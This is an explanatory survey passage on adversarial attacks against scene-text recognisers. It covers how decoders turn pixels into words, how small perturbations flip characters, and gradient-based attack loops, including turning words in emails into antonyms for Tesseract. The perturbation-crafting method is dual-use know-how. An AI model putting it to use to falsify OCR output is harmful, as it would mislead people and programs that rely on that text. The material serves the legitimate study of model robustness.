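# Adversarial attacks on scene-text recognition: how small pixel changes alter recognised characters and words

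## How a text recogniser turns an image into a word, and what counts as an attack

Scene-text recognition (STR) is the task of reading the characters in a cropped photograph of a word, such as one on a shop sign or number plate. A recogniser takes the crop and outputs a string of characters. An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to the crop that cause the recogniser to output a different string, although a person still reads the original word.

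Yuan, He and colleagues (2018) gave an early example in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*. They used the recogniser's gradients to compute a faint pattern, which they added to a crop of the word "IMPORTED". The recogniser read the altered image as "BUSINESS", which also has eight letters but differs from "IMPORTED" at every position. Only the brightness of the pixels had changed, by amounts a person can hardly see. The letters on the sign, the size of the crop and the recogniser stayed the same.

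### From pixels to frames

*What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2019) divides existing recognisers into four stages: a transformation that straightens the text, feature extraction, sequence modelling and prediction. Some recognisers skip the first or third stage.

Photographs of words vary in shape, so each is first resized. The networks that Baek and colleagues compared take a greyscale image 32 pixels high and 100 wide, or 3,200 pixels in total. Each pixel is a single number, which Yuan and colleagues put on a scale from −1 to 1. Some recognisers also have a transformation stage, which straightens curved or slanted text. A small network marks points along the upper and lower edges of the word, and the stage warps the image so that those points fall on a straight rectangle.

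A convolutional network extracts the features. It slides small filters, mostly three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Pooling layers in between shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) introduced a standard example, CRNN (Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network). In Baek and colleagues' version, the grid of 100 by 32 shrinks to 50 by 16, then to 25 by 8, 25 by 4 and 25 by 2, and ends as a single row of 24 columns with 512 numbers in each. (Shi and colleagues give 25 columns for an image of the same size.) Each column, called a frame, describes one vertical slice of the image.

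These slices overlap. The layer sizes that Baek and colleagues list imply that each frame sits four pixels to the right of the previous one, but its 512 numbers depend on a strip up to 46 pixels wide, nearly half the crop's width. A single pixel near the middle therefore feeds into eleven or twelve frames.

Most of these designs then add recurrent layers. CRNN has two layers of bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that passes information along the frames in both directions. Shi and colleagues used it for context, because "il" is easier to read when the network can compare the heights of the two letters. After these layers, every frame can depend on every pixel in the crop. Later designs often use Transformer layers instead, in which information passes directly between all parts of the image. PARSeq, introduced in *Scene Text Recognition with Permuted Autoregressive Sequence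 Models* (Bautista and Atienza, 2022), cuts a 128-by-32-pixel crop into 128 small patches and passes them through twelve such layers.

### From frames to a word

The last stage has to turn 24 frames into a word of perhaps four letters, even though the number of letters and their positions are not known in advance. There are two main ways to do this.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels every frame with either a character or a "blank", which stands for no character. With 26 letters, 10 digits and the blank, there are 37 possible labels. For each frame, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every label and then converts the logits into probabilities. An alignment is a choice of one label for each frame. To turn an alignment into a string, the decoder merges adjacent repeated labels and then removes the blanks. Shi and colleagues give the example "--hh-e-l-ll-oo--",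 which becomes "hello" (each dash is a blank). Without the blank between the two groups of l's, they would merge into a single l.

The probability of an alignment π is the product of the probabilities of its labels, frame by frame:

p(π | image) = p₁(π₁) × p₂(π₂) × … × p₂₄(π₂₄)

Many alignments collapse to the same word, so the probability of the word is a sum:

p(word | image) = Σ p(π | image), over all alignments π that collapse to the word

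The sum for "coat" covers 3,108,105 alignments in 24 frames, but a standard procedure, the forward-backward algorithm, computes it without listing them. Training uses this sum. No practical method finds the word with the highest total exactly, so when reading an image, Shi and colleagues approximate it by taking the most probable label at each frame and collapsing the result.

Picking the most probable label at each frame does not always produce the word with the highest total probability across alignments. Suppose there are only two frames, and each gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three alignments collapse to "a", with a total probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64, but the decoder picks the blank twice and outputs nothing. An attacker who has made a target word probable must therefore still run the decoder to find out whether the attack worked. With this decoding method,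 the output can change only if a different label becomes the most probable at some frame.

An attention decoder works one character at a time. At each step it assigns a weight to every frame, adds up the frames' features in those proportions, and combines the result with the character it has just output and with an internal state. From this it computes probabilities for the 36 characters and for an end marker, and the word is finished when the end marker wins. The probability of a word is a product of conditional probabilities:

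p(word | image) = p(c₁ | image) × p(c₂ | c₁, image) × … × p(end | c₁ … cₙ, image)

An attention decoder predicts each character using the ones before it, so a wrong character becomes part of the input to the next step. In CTC, once the network has computed its features, the label chosen at one frame doesn't affect the label chosen at the next. Using earlier characters lets the attention decoder learn which letters tend to follow which, and Baek and colleagues show it filling in letters that were hidden in the photograph. But attention is slower, adding an average of 17.1 milliseconds per image in their tests, compared with 0.1 for CTC.

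### The recognisers in use and the recognisers under attack

Attack research has relied heavily on five older designs. Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked all five in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (2020), using trained parameters released by Baek and colleagues. The accuracies below are the shares of words each design read correctly in Baek and colleagues' comparison. VGG and ResNet are two types of convolutional network, and ResNet has many more layers.

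| Recogniser | Year | Straightens text | Convolutional network | Recurrent layers | Decoder | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 2015 | no | VGG | yes | CTC | 78.4% |
| Rosetta | 2018 | no | ResNet | no | CTC | 80.0% |
| STAR-Net | 2016 | yes | ResNet | yes | CTC | 82.9% |
| RARE | 2016 | yes | VGG | yes | attention | 82.0% |
| TRBA | 2019 | yes | ResNet | yes | attention | 84.0% |

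TRBA is the best of the 24 combinations of parts that Baek and colleagues tried. *What If We Only Use Real Datasets for Scene Text Recognition?* (Baek, Matsui and Aizawa, 2021) describes it as a variant of RARE.

The test images are 8,539 crops from seven collections. Four contain mostly level, evenly spaced text: IIIT5K-Words (3,000 crops), Street View Text or SVT (647), ICDAR 2003 (867) and ICDAR 2013 (1,015). The other three, ICDAR 2015 (2,077), SVT Perspective (645) and CUTE80 (288), contain text that is blurred, tilted or curved. Several of the collections exist in more than one version, and Baek and colleagues warn that the choice of ICDAR 2013 version alone can change a result by more than 15%. Xu and colleagues list 2,556 images for IIIT5K-Words where Baek and colleagues list 3,000, so success rates "on IIIT5K" in two attack papers may come from different images.

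Recognisers have improved since then. When Bautista and Atienza trained several designs on real photographs in 2022, PARSeq correctly read 96.0% of the standard test words, TRBA 95.2% and CRNN 88.5%. On three larger and harder collections, the figures were 84.1%, 81.3% and 56.3%. PARSeq can output characters one by one, as an attention decoder does, or all at once. It can then revise its first answer, using the characters on both sides of each position as context.

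Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *SVTRv2* that CTC models remain widely used in applications because they are simple and fast, and that commercial engines have adopted one of them, SVTR. Its successor, SVTRv2, resizes each crop according to its shape. A crop of 32 by 100 pixels would become 40 by 112 and yield 28 frames. Du and colleagues retrained 24 recognisers on the same data and tested them on the newer Union14M-Benchmark, which includes artistic, curved and multi-word text. SVTRv2 was more accurate and faster than most of the encoder-decoder models, which include attention decoders.

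Results on CRNN therefore concern a type of decoder that is still in use, though the network before the decoder has changed a great deal. TRBA is less like current models, because recent models with attention mostly use Transformers where TRBA uses an LSTM.

### Goals, access and size

Here x is the original crop and δ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. An adversarial example is an image x + δ for which the recogniser outputs the wrong string, although it read x correctly and δ is small. The recogniser must have read x correctly because recognisers also make many mistakes on unaltered images. All 24 of Baek and colleagues' combinations failed to read the same 644 of the 8,539 test crops, so a wrong output on one of those would not show that an attack had worked.

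An untargeted attack only has to make the recogniser output a wrong string, whereas a targeted attack has to make it output a string the attacker chose beforehand, such as "BUSINESS".

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, which Yuan and colleagues assume, the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, and can compute how changing any pixel would affect the output. With score-based access the attacker sees only the output probabilities, and with string-only access only the returned text. Many papers group the last two together as "black-box". *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (2024), for example, divides attacks by whether the attacker can access the model's parameters. This grouping hides a large difference, because an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell when a change has brought a character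 closer to being misread, while one who sees only the text sees no difference until the character changes.

Researchers commonly measure the size of a perturbation in three ways. The L0 size is the number of pixels changed. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any one pixel. The table shows four perturbations with exactly the same L2 size, applied to a 3,200-pixel crop whose pixel values are on a scale from −1 to 1.

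| Pixels changed (L0) | Change at each pixel (L-infinity) | The same in grey levels, out of 255 | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 0.018 | about 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | about 64 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | about 128 | 1 |

The first row is a dense attack, which changes most pixels slightly. The last two are few-pixel attacks, which change a handful of pixels by a lot. An L2 size of 1 is realistic, since Xu and colleagues report averages mostly between 1.0 and 1.4 for targeted attacks on the five recognisers. They also capped the change to each pixel at 0.2, which rules out the last two rows. Turning four pixels from black to white gives an L2 size of 4 but changes only about one pixel in 800, so it is a larger attack than theirs by L2 size and a smaller one by number of pixels changed.

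### Why a string is not a class label

Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, so an attacker can only replace one label with another. An attack on a text recogniser can also make the answer longer or shorter. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "coat", which can become "coats" by insertion, "cost" by substitution or "cot" by deletion. A recogniser also has far more possible answers, including about 2.8 trillion strings of eight letters and digits.

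Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. It works better than comparing strings position by position when their lengths differ. For example, if a recogniser reads "coat" as "ccoat", the edit distance is 1 because the output has one extra character, but only the first character still matches by position.

An attack's measured success also depends on whether one counts words or characters. Suppose an attacker wants "IMPORTED" read as "EXPORTED", and the recogniser outputs "EMPORTED". As an untargeted attack, this scores 100%, because the usual word-level score, which Bautista and Atienza describe, counts a word as correct only if every character matches. As a targeted attack, it scores 0%, because the output is not the chosen word. Counting characters can give 12.5%, because one of the eight original letters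 changed, or 50%, because the attacker achieved one of the two intended substitutions.

The attacker's goal also affects the size of the perturbation. When Xu and colleagues attacked TRBA on IIIT5K-Words, the average L2 size was 0.56 when any wrong string counted as success and 1.21 when the attack had to make two chosen substitutions. Yuan and colleagues set a harder task, using whole words of the same length as the original as targets. Both teams report success rates close to 100% for targeted attacks, although their tasks were very different.

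An attack's success rate should be reported with the size of its pixel changes. With one setting, Yuan and colleagues' basic attack succeeded on 99.90% of the ICDAR 2013 images, with an average L2 size of 3.57. With another, it succeeded on only 53.38%, with an average of 0.44. These averages cover only successful attacks, so the second may be low partly because it leaves out the more difficult images, on which the attack failed.

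## How a small change in scores becomes a different word

At each frame or decoding step, a recogniser scores every possible label and normally chooses the one with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. To change a character, a perturbation has to raise another label's score above that of the original label. Whether a small pixel change can do that depends on how wide the margin is and how strongly the pixels affect it.

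### Margins in probabilities and in logits

Suppose a frame gives "a" a probability of 0.50 and the blank 0.45. The margin in probabilities is 0.05. The margin in logits follows from softmax, the formula that turns logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all labels j

The sum is the same for every label at that frame, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

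m = z_a − z_blank = ln(p(a) / p(blank)) = ln(0.50 / 0.45) ≈ 0.105

Both margins are zero when the two labels tie, but otherwise they can give different impressions of how close the labels are. Probabilities of 0.20 and 0.18 also have a logit margin of 0.105, although they differ by only 0.02. Near certainty, large differences in logits barely change the probabilities. A frame with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005 has a logit margin of 5.3, and one with 0.999 and 0.0005 has a logit margin of 7.6, yet both probability margins are close to 1. Logits are more useful for studying attacks because the network computes them directly from the pixels.

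The logit margin depends on the probabilities of both the most likely label and the second most likely. If "a" has a probability of 0.50 and a blank has 0.45, the margin is about 0.1. If "a" still has 0.50 but 25 other labels share the rest equally, each has 0.02 and the margin is 3.2, about thirty times as large.

### How one frame deletes or adds a letter

Suppose a CTC recogniser labels seven frames "c-oa-t-", where each dash is a blank, and collapses these labels to "coat". Only the fourth frame carries the "a", with a probability of 0.50 against 0.45 for the blank. A perturbation that moves more than 0.025 of probability from "a" to the blank makes the blank more likely. For example, moving 0.03 leaves "a" with 0.47 and the blank with 0.48, so the labels become "c-o--t-" and the word becomes "cot".

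Other single-frame changes have different effects:

| Frame that changes | New labels | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "a" becomes a blank | c-o--t- | cot |
| "a" becomes "s" | c-os-t- | cost |
| the blank after "a" becomes "s" | c-oast- | coast |
| the last blank becomes "s" | c-oa-ts | coats |
| the blank after "c" becomes "o" | cooa-t- | coat |

The last row shows that a frame's label can change without changing the word, because the extra "o" merges with its neighbour. If "a" had won two adjacent frames, turning one of them into a blank would also have made no difference. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006), which introduced CTC, reports that a trained network tends to output short spikes separated by confident blanks. That work was on speech, but if a text recogniser behaves the same way, a letter may depend on a single frame.

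Double letters depend on a blank as well. The labels "bo-ok--" give "book". If the blank between the two o's becomes an "o", the labels are "boook--" and the three o's merge to give "bok", so the attacker has deleted a letter by making "o" more probable. Because this blank is required, the four-letter word "book" needs at least five frames.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

These examples use greedy decoding, also called best-path decoding, which takes the top label at each frame. The result is not always the word with the highest total probability, as the two-frame example in the previous section showed. Graves warns in his later book, *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, that greedy decoding is particularly prone to such errors when the network weakly predicts a label over several consecutive frames.

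Beam search comes closer to a string's total probability. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes a decoder that keeps a fixed number of the most probable alignments at each frame, adds up the probabilities of those that collapse to the same string, and returns the string with the largest sum. Graves and colleagues proposed prefix search, a more thorough method that always finds the most probable word if it has enough time, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of frames.

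How much an attacker must change the scores depends on the decoder. In the "coat" example, the perturbation left "a" at 0.47 and the blank at 0.48 in the fourth frame. If the fifth frame gives "a" 0.30 and the blank 0.70, and the frames for the other letters are certain, greedy decoding reads "cot". The total probability of "cot" is 0.48 × 0.70 = 0.336. "Coat" gets 0.47 from the alignments with "a" in the fourth frame and 0.48 × 0.30 = 0.144 from the one with "a" only in the fifth, for a total of 0.614. A decoder that adds up the alignments therefore still reads "coat". To delete the letter by changing only the fourth frame, the attacker would have to raise the blank there from 0.45 to about 0.68, an increase of 0.23, which is about nine times what greedy decoding required.

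Beam search can help keep a low-scoring letter that is in the image, but it can also insert one that isn't. Suppose that only the blank and "s" have any probability in the two frames after the "t" of "coat". Greedy decoding adds an "s" only if "s" passes 0.5 in at least one frame. A decoder that adds up alignments outputs "coats" once "s" passes 0.293 in both frames, because the chance that both are blank has then fallen below one half.

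Beam search does not stop attacks. Tesseract, a widely used open-source system for reading printed text, uses beam search, but Song and Shmatikov still made Tesseract read words as their antonyms. Their attack raised the total probability of the target word, which beam search approximates.

### How one wrong character affects an attention decoder

Unlike CTC, an attention decoder uses each character it outputs as input to the next step. Xu and colleagues write the logits at step t as

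z_t = f(h_{t−1}, c_{t−1})

where h is the decoder's internal state and c the character it has just output. The image also enters the calculation, through the attention weights. If c_{t−1} changes, the decoder computes every later margin under different conditions.

Suppose a decoder is reading "quit". At the second step, the image alone gives "u" a logit 0.5 higher than "o", and the previous output "q" raises that margin by 3, to 3.5, because "u" nearly always follows "q". If a perturbation changes the "q" to a "g", the previous letter instead shifts the margin by 1 towards "o". The margin for "u" is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the decoder outputs "o" even though the part of the image that shows the "u" has not changed. Real decoders do not simply add the two influences, but their output still depends on both. An error can also leave later letters unchanged, as when "coat" becomes "cost".

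An attention decoder has no blank to put in place of a deleted letter, so to read "coat" as "cot" it must output "t" at the third step and the end marker at the fourth. If only the third step changes, the result may be "cott". In a longer word, every letter after the deleted one must move one step earlier. But an attacker can remove the whole end of a word by making the end marker score highest at an earlier step.

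Beam search can also help here, by keeping several partial words instead of only one. Suppose "a" has a probability of 0.47 and "b" 0.48 at the first step, but the best next character has a probability of 0.95 after "a" and only 0.50 after "b". Greedy decoding chooses "b" and gets a string with a total probability of 0.24, while the best string beginning with "a" has 0.45. Slossberg, Anschel and colleagues (2022), in *On Calibration of Scene-Text Recognition Models*, tested beam search on five attention recognisers using ordinary photographs. Keeping five candidates raised accuracy by between 0.20 and 0.64 percentage points. The gain on attacked photographs could be larger or smaller.

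### The weakest position and the confidence of the word

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model misreads a single character. Xu and colleagues therefore lower the probabilities of all the characters in the correct word and stop as soon as the output differs from it. Margins of 5 on nine letters don't protect a word if the tenth letter has a margin of 0.1.

In a targeted attack, the attacker needs a particular word and can't simply choose the easiest change. Suppose that in the fourth frame of "coat", "s" has a probability of 0.01. Turning "a" into a blank requires closing a gap of 0.105, but turning it into "s" requires closing a gap of ln(0.50 / 0.01), or 3.9. The attacker also has to keep every other character as the target requires. This helps explain why Xu and colleagues' targeted attacks needed larger changes than their untargeted ones.

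Many recognisers report a single confidence for the whole word, often the product of the confidences at each step. In an example from Slossberg and colleagues, a recogniser reads "BMW" with confidences of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.98, which multiply to 0.93. A single confidence doesn't show which position is weak. A word with five steps at 0.95 has a confidence of about 0.77, and so does a word with four steps at 0.999 and one at 0.777. If a single rival holds all the remaining probability at each step, every margin in the word with equal confidences is 2.9, but the smallest margin in the other is only 1.2.

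No step can have a lower confidence than the product, so a high product limits how weak any step can be. At a word confidence of 0.77, the strongest rival at any step has at most 0.23, so every margin is at least 1.2. Below 0.5, word confidence no longer guarantees any margin. A confidence of 0.46 could come from fifteen steps at 0.95, all with large margins, or from a single doubtful step at 0.46 whose rival has 0.45.

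### How far a perturbation can move a margin

The gradient of a margin gives the rate at which the margin changes when each pixel changes. Write g_i for the gradient at pixel i and δ_i for the change to that pixel. For small changes,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the added terms to be as negative as possible. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best choice is to move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin then falls by

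ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

which is the L-infinity budget times the sum of the absolute gradients. If the attacker may change only k pixels, each by up to R, the best choice is the k pixels with the largest absolute gradients, and the margin falls by

R × (the sum of the k largest |g_i|)

If the change can have an L2 size of at most ρ, the best change to each pixel is proportional to its gradient, and the fall is ρ times the length of the gradient, √(g₁² + … + gₙ²).

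Made-up gradients show how dense and few-pixel attacks can lower the margin by similar amounts. In a crop of 3,200 pixels with a mean absolute gradient of 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 can lower the margin by 3,200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.32. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, that change is little more than one grey level out of 255. Changing only three pixels by 1 each, or about 128 grey levels, can lower the margin by 0.30 if their gradients are 0.1. Either drop is nearly three times the one needed to change the "a" in "coat".

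The dense attack adds up thousands of tiny effects, whereas the few-pixel attack relies on a few pixels with unusually large gradients. If all the gradients were 0.01, changing three pixels would lower the margin by only 0.03. Gradients vary across an image. Yuan and colleagues attacked strings of handwritten digits and found larger gradients at the edges of the digits around the position they wanted to change.

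The first position to fail is the one with the smallest ratio of margin to summed absolute gradients, which is not always the one with the smallest margin. A position with a margin of 0.3 and absolute gradients that add up to 32 fails when ε reaches 0.0094, while one with a margin of 0.2 and absolute gradients that add up to 10 doesn't fail until ε reaches 0.02.

By the same reasoning, if an attack has to make two edits that are equally hard and have unrelated gradients, the L2 size of the change should grow by a factor of roughly √2, or 41%. Xu and colleagues compared targets one and two edits away on ICDAR 2015, and the average size grew by 22% to 30% across the five recognisers. For CRNN it went from 1.11 to 1.43. The increase may be smaller than predicted because neighbouring frames depend on many of the same pixels, so part of the change can contribute to both edits.

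### Where the approximation fails

All of these formulas assume that the gradients stay the same while the pixels change, which is a poor assumption for large changes. For example, if a pixel has a gradient of 0.1 but its effect weakens as it changes, a change of d might lower the margin by 0.1d − 0.1d². For a change of 0.01, the result is within 1% of the straight-line estimate. For a change of 1, the effect is zero. Few-pixel attacks make large changes to each pixel, so they are harder to predict from gradients at the original image. In dense attacks, changing thousands of pixels together can produce interactions that the formulas leave out.

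Parts of the network also switch abruptly. A pooling layer passes on only the largest value in a block, so a pixel that affects only the smaller values has zero gradient through that layer until it changes enough to make one of them the largest. In recognisers that straighten the text, a perturbation can move the whole word by shifting the points that guide the warp. With an attention decoder, the gradients for later steps no longer apply once an earlier character changes.

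The strongest rival can also change. A perturbation meant to raise the blank's score above that of "a" may raise the score of "s" above both, so an attacker who will accept any error has to do the calculation for each rival. Pixel values also limit the attack, because a black pixel can't get any darker and an ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels. In the dense example, closing the margin of 0.105 would take a change of 0.42 of a grey level at every pixel. The file can't store that fraction, but changing about 42% of the pixels by one full level would have roughly the same effect.

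Margins and gradients are also specific to each image. Song and Shmatikov point out that a perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", even though both changes replace "in" with "ex". The network also uses the surrounding letters to compute its features.

For these reasons the results are estimates, and a recogniser can fail under a smaller change than they predict. Gradient-based attacks usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradients after each one.

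### Measurements of confidence

In a calibrated recogniser, confidence matches accuracy, so 70% of the words it reads with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Slossberg and colleagues measured the calibration of eight recognisers from 2020 or earlier on the seven standard collections. They sorted the words by confidence into equal groups and found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these gaps is the expected calibration error, shown here in percentage points.

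| Recogniser | Decoder | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues' design, no LSTM | CTC | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| The same with LSTM | CTC | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Baek and colleagues' design, no LSTM | attention | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| The same with LSTM | attention | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| ASTER | attention | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| SCATTER | attention | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| KISS | Transformer | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| SEED | attention | 5.7 | 2.0 |

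The errors were mostly overconfidence. In one example, a recogniser misread "COFFEE" as "COFEEE" with 95.6% confidence, which calibration reduced to 45.3%.

The method they used, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number T, chosen on separate images. With T = 2, a margin of 0.105 becomes 0.053, but the gradients also halve, so a perturbation of the same size still closes the margin. Temperature scaling therefore makes greedy decoding no harder to attack, even though the same recogniser can report 95.6% or 45.3% confidence for an image depending on T. *Improving Automatic Text Recognition with Language Models in the PyLaia Open-Source Library* (2024) also notes that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of predictions unchanged. Beam search in an attention decoder is an exception, because scaling can reorder the total scores of whole words. When Slossberg and colleagues calibrated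 first, the gain from keeping five candidates rose to between 0.29 and 0.81 points.

They also found that calibrating each character separately made the word confidences of attention decoders worse than no calibration at all. It helped CTC decoders, but less than calibrating whole words did. They attribute this to errors at different steps being related. Suppose each of two characters is correct 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the word is correct 81% of the time, but if they always occur together, it is correct 90% of the time. An accurate 90% confidence for each character is consistent with both.

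Later work has also found overconfidence. *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model* (2023) reports it in ASTER and in models built from Baek and colleagues' components. Peng (2023) found in *Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration* that the degree of overconfidence varies with how hard an image is to read. In work on sharpening low-resolution text images, *NCAP* (2025) found that fine-tuning a recogniser only on the correct labels, each treated as certain, made it overconfident.

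None of these calibration results shows how attacks affect confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns, in its advice on testing document readers, that an average can hide a group of images on which the confidences are badly wrong. Attacked images could be such a group.

The two main attack studies on scene text, by Yuan and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, report success rates, L2 perturbation sizes and numbers of iterations, but not margins or probabilities before and after the attack. Yuan and colleagues say that the CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the target word's probability, falls very fast, but they don't give the probabilities.

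The published L2 sizes give only indirect evidence about margins, because the size needed to change a character is, to first order, its margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels. For untargeted attacks on IIIT5K-Words, Xu and colleagues' average sizes were 0.32 for Rosetta and 0.89 for CRNN. Rosetta may have smaller margins, or its margins may be more sensitive to pixel changes. For example, a margin of 0.32 with a gradient of length 1 and a margin of 3.2 with a gradient of length 10 both give a size of 0.32.

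## Attacks that use the model's gradients

An attacker with white-box access can search for a small perturbation by gradient descent, the same method used to train the recogniser, but adjusting the image's pixels instead of the model's parameters. Song and Shmatikov, Yuan and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all attacked recognisers this way between 2018 and 2020.

### The objective and the search

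All three teams minimise some version of this objective:

L(x′, target) + λ × ‖x′ − x‖²

Here x′ is the altered image, L is the negative logarithm of the target string's probability, and the last term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The constant λ sets the weight of this size relative to the loss. Song and Shmatikov multiply L by a constant c instead, so their c = 20 corresponds to λ = 0.05. For an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss of the correct string.

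With a CTC decoder, the loss L is the negative log of the total probability of all alignments that collapse to the target. With an attention decoder, L is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the target characters, and at each step the attacker feeds the decoder the target's earlier characters as if it had already output them.

The labels "c-oa-t-" for "coat" illustrate how the CTC loss, L, guides the search. Suppose only the fourth frame is uncertain, with probabilities of 0.50 for "a", 0.45 for the blank and 0.05 for "s". The target "cot" then has a probability of 0.45, and L = −ln 0.45 = 0.80. The gradient of L with respect to each logit is the label's current probability minus its share of the target's alignments. All these alignments have a blank in the fourth frame, so the gradients are −0.55 for the blank, 0.50 for "a" and 0.05 for "s". Gradient descent therefore raises the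 blank's logit and lowers those of "a" and "s". Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, converts these gradients into a gradient for each pixel.

The search runs as a loop:

1. Write each pixel as x′ = tanh(w), and choose w so that x′ starts at or very near the original image.
2. Run the recogniser on x′ and compute the objective.
3. Backpropagate to find the gradient for every w.
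4. Move every w a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.
5. Decode the new image. If the output is the target, keep the image if its perturbation is the smallest so far.
6. Return to step 2 until the objective stops improving or the iterations run out.

The change of variable in step 1 lets the optimiser change w freely without producing an invalid pixel, because tanh(w) always lies between −1 and 1. However, pixels close to black or white respond slowly to changes in w. At a pixel value of 0.9, a small change in w changes the pixel by only 0.19 times as much. The formula in step 1 is Yuan and colleagues' version. The one Song and Shmatikov print has an extra division by two, which would confine the pixels to half the range and is presumably a misprint.

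Xu and colleagues adjust the pixels directly. They divide the gradient by its length and take a step of a set L2 length, which starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.01. They limit the change in any pixel to 0.2.

A simplified case shows why λ is hard to choose. Suppose a frame has only two possible labels, the original label leads by a margin of 0.105, and a perturbation of L2 size r lowers the margin by r. When the two labels are tied, L falls at a rate of 0.5 while the penalty rises at a rate of 2λr, so the label flips only if λ is below about 2.4. With λ = 0.1, the search continues to a size of about 1.2, nearly twelve times the size needed to flip the label, because L keeps falling after the flip. But with a margin of 5, the same λ would be too large and the attack would fail. The attacker therefore has to choose λ separately for each image or stop as soon as the output changes.

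The squared penalty is also why these attacks are mostly dense, meaning that they change many pixels. A single change of 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred changes of 0.01, so the optimiser spreads the perturbation over every pixel that helps the attack. None of the three teams reports how many pixels changed.

### Turning words into their antonyms

Song and Shmatikov attacked version 4.00 alpha of Tesseract, which reads printed text one line at a time and was not built for photographed words. Its network still resembles CRNN, with a convolutional layer, four LSTM layers and one frame for every three pixels of width.

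One experiment on Tesseract used 120 pairs of antonyms, such as "ascend" and "descend", from the lexical database WordNet. The words in each pair were the same part of speech and close in spelling, with an edit distance of at most 2 for words of up to five letters, 3 for six to nine letters and 4 for longer words. Each word was rendered in 16 font styles, and the attack ran for 1,000 iterations per image. Tesseract read 79% of the altered words as their antonyms in plain Courier, and between 88% and 97% in the other 15 styles.

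The changes had an average L2 size between 2.7 and 3.4. The attacker could not simply make them larger to succeed on the remaining words, because Tesseract returns nothing for an image it classifies as too noisy. It rejected one altered image of "implicitly" at a size of only 2.34.

To attack a whole document, Song and Shmatikov perturb only the lines that contain a chosen word, then put those lines back on the page. They say the perturbation affects "only a tiny fraction of the pixels in the input image", but give no number. The fraction is of the whole page, most of which the attack leaves unchanged, so it could be tiny even if the attack changes the pixels in the attacked words densely.

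They tried this on Hillary Clinton's published emails, 2,207 of which, out of 7,945, contain words from the antonym list. In one about Afghanistan, they changed "increase" to "decrease" and "increases" to "decreases", so that in Tesseract's output the United States was cutting its forces while its allies added more. In another, they moved a dinner from Tuesday, May 19 to Thursday, May 21, and changed a 5-minute visit to a 50-minute one. Antonyms don't always fit their new context ("fired the barn" becomes "hired the barn"), but a reader of the output would see nothing wrong with a changed date.

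Many programs process text from OCR (optical character recognition) without anyone reading it first, so an attacker's new text only has to mislead the program and need not make sense. Song and Shmatikov attacked classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. They looked for replacements within two edits of each word, ranked them by how much they lowered the score of the correct label, and applied them in that order until the classifier chose the wrong label. They then altered the images so that Tesseract would output the new text. In one review, "fun" became "junk" and "best" became "mess", and the positive score fell from 0.91 to 0.07.

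The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on 250 reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, and from 100% to 0% on 250 from IMDB. Accuracy started at 100% because Song and Shmatikov used only reviews that the classifier labelled correctly and that they had already managed to attack as plain text. The results therefore show that Tesseract passes a working text attack on to the classifier, but they are weaker evidence of how often such an attack exists. Pushing the correct label's score below 0.1 on Rotten Tomatoes required replacing about 30% of the words, while pushing it below 0.01 on IMDB required replacing 1% to 2%.

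### Learning the balance instead of searching for it

An attacker can find a suitable λ for each image by running the whole search several times with different values. Yuan and colleagues tried this on CRNN, with values between 0.01 and 1,000, and compared it with a method that adjusts the balance during a single run. These are their results on ICDAR 2013:

| Method | Success rate | Average L2 size | Average iterations |
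|---|---|---|---|
| λ fixed at 0.1 | 99.90% | 3.57 | 1,622 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 88.55% | 1.75 | 527 |
| λ fixed at 10 | 53.38% | 0.44 | 180 |
| Search over λ, 3 steps | 100% | 1.64 | 1,532 |
| Search over λ, 10 steps | 100% | 1.58 | 2,139 |
| Learned weights | 100% | 2.15 | 480 |

Their method treats the two terms as separate tasks, each with its own uncertainty. It models the original image as the altered image plus random noise of scale λ₁, and it divides the logits by λ₂². After some approximation, the objective becomes

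D/λ₁² + C/λ₂² + ln λ₁² + T ln λ₂² + 1/λ₂²

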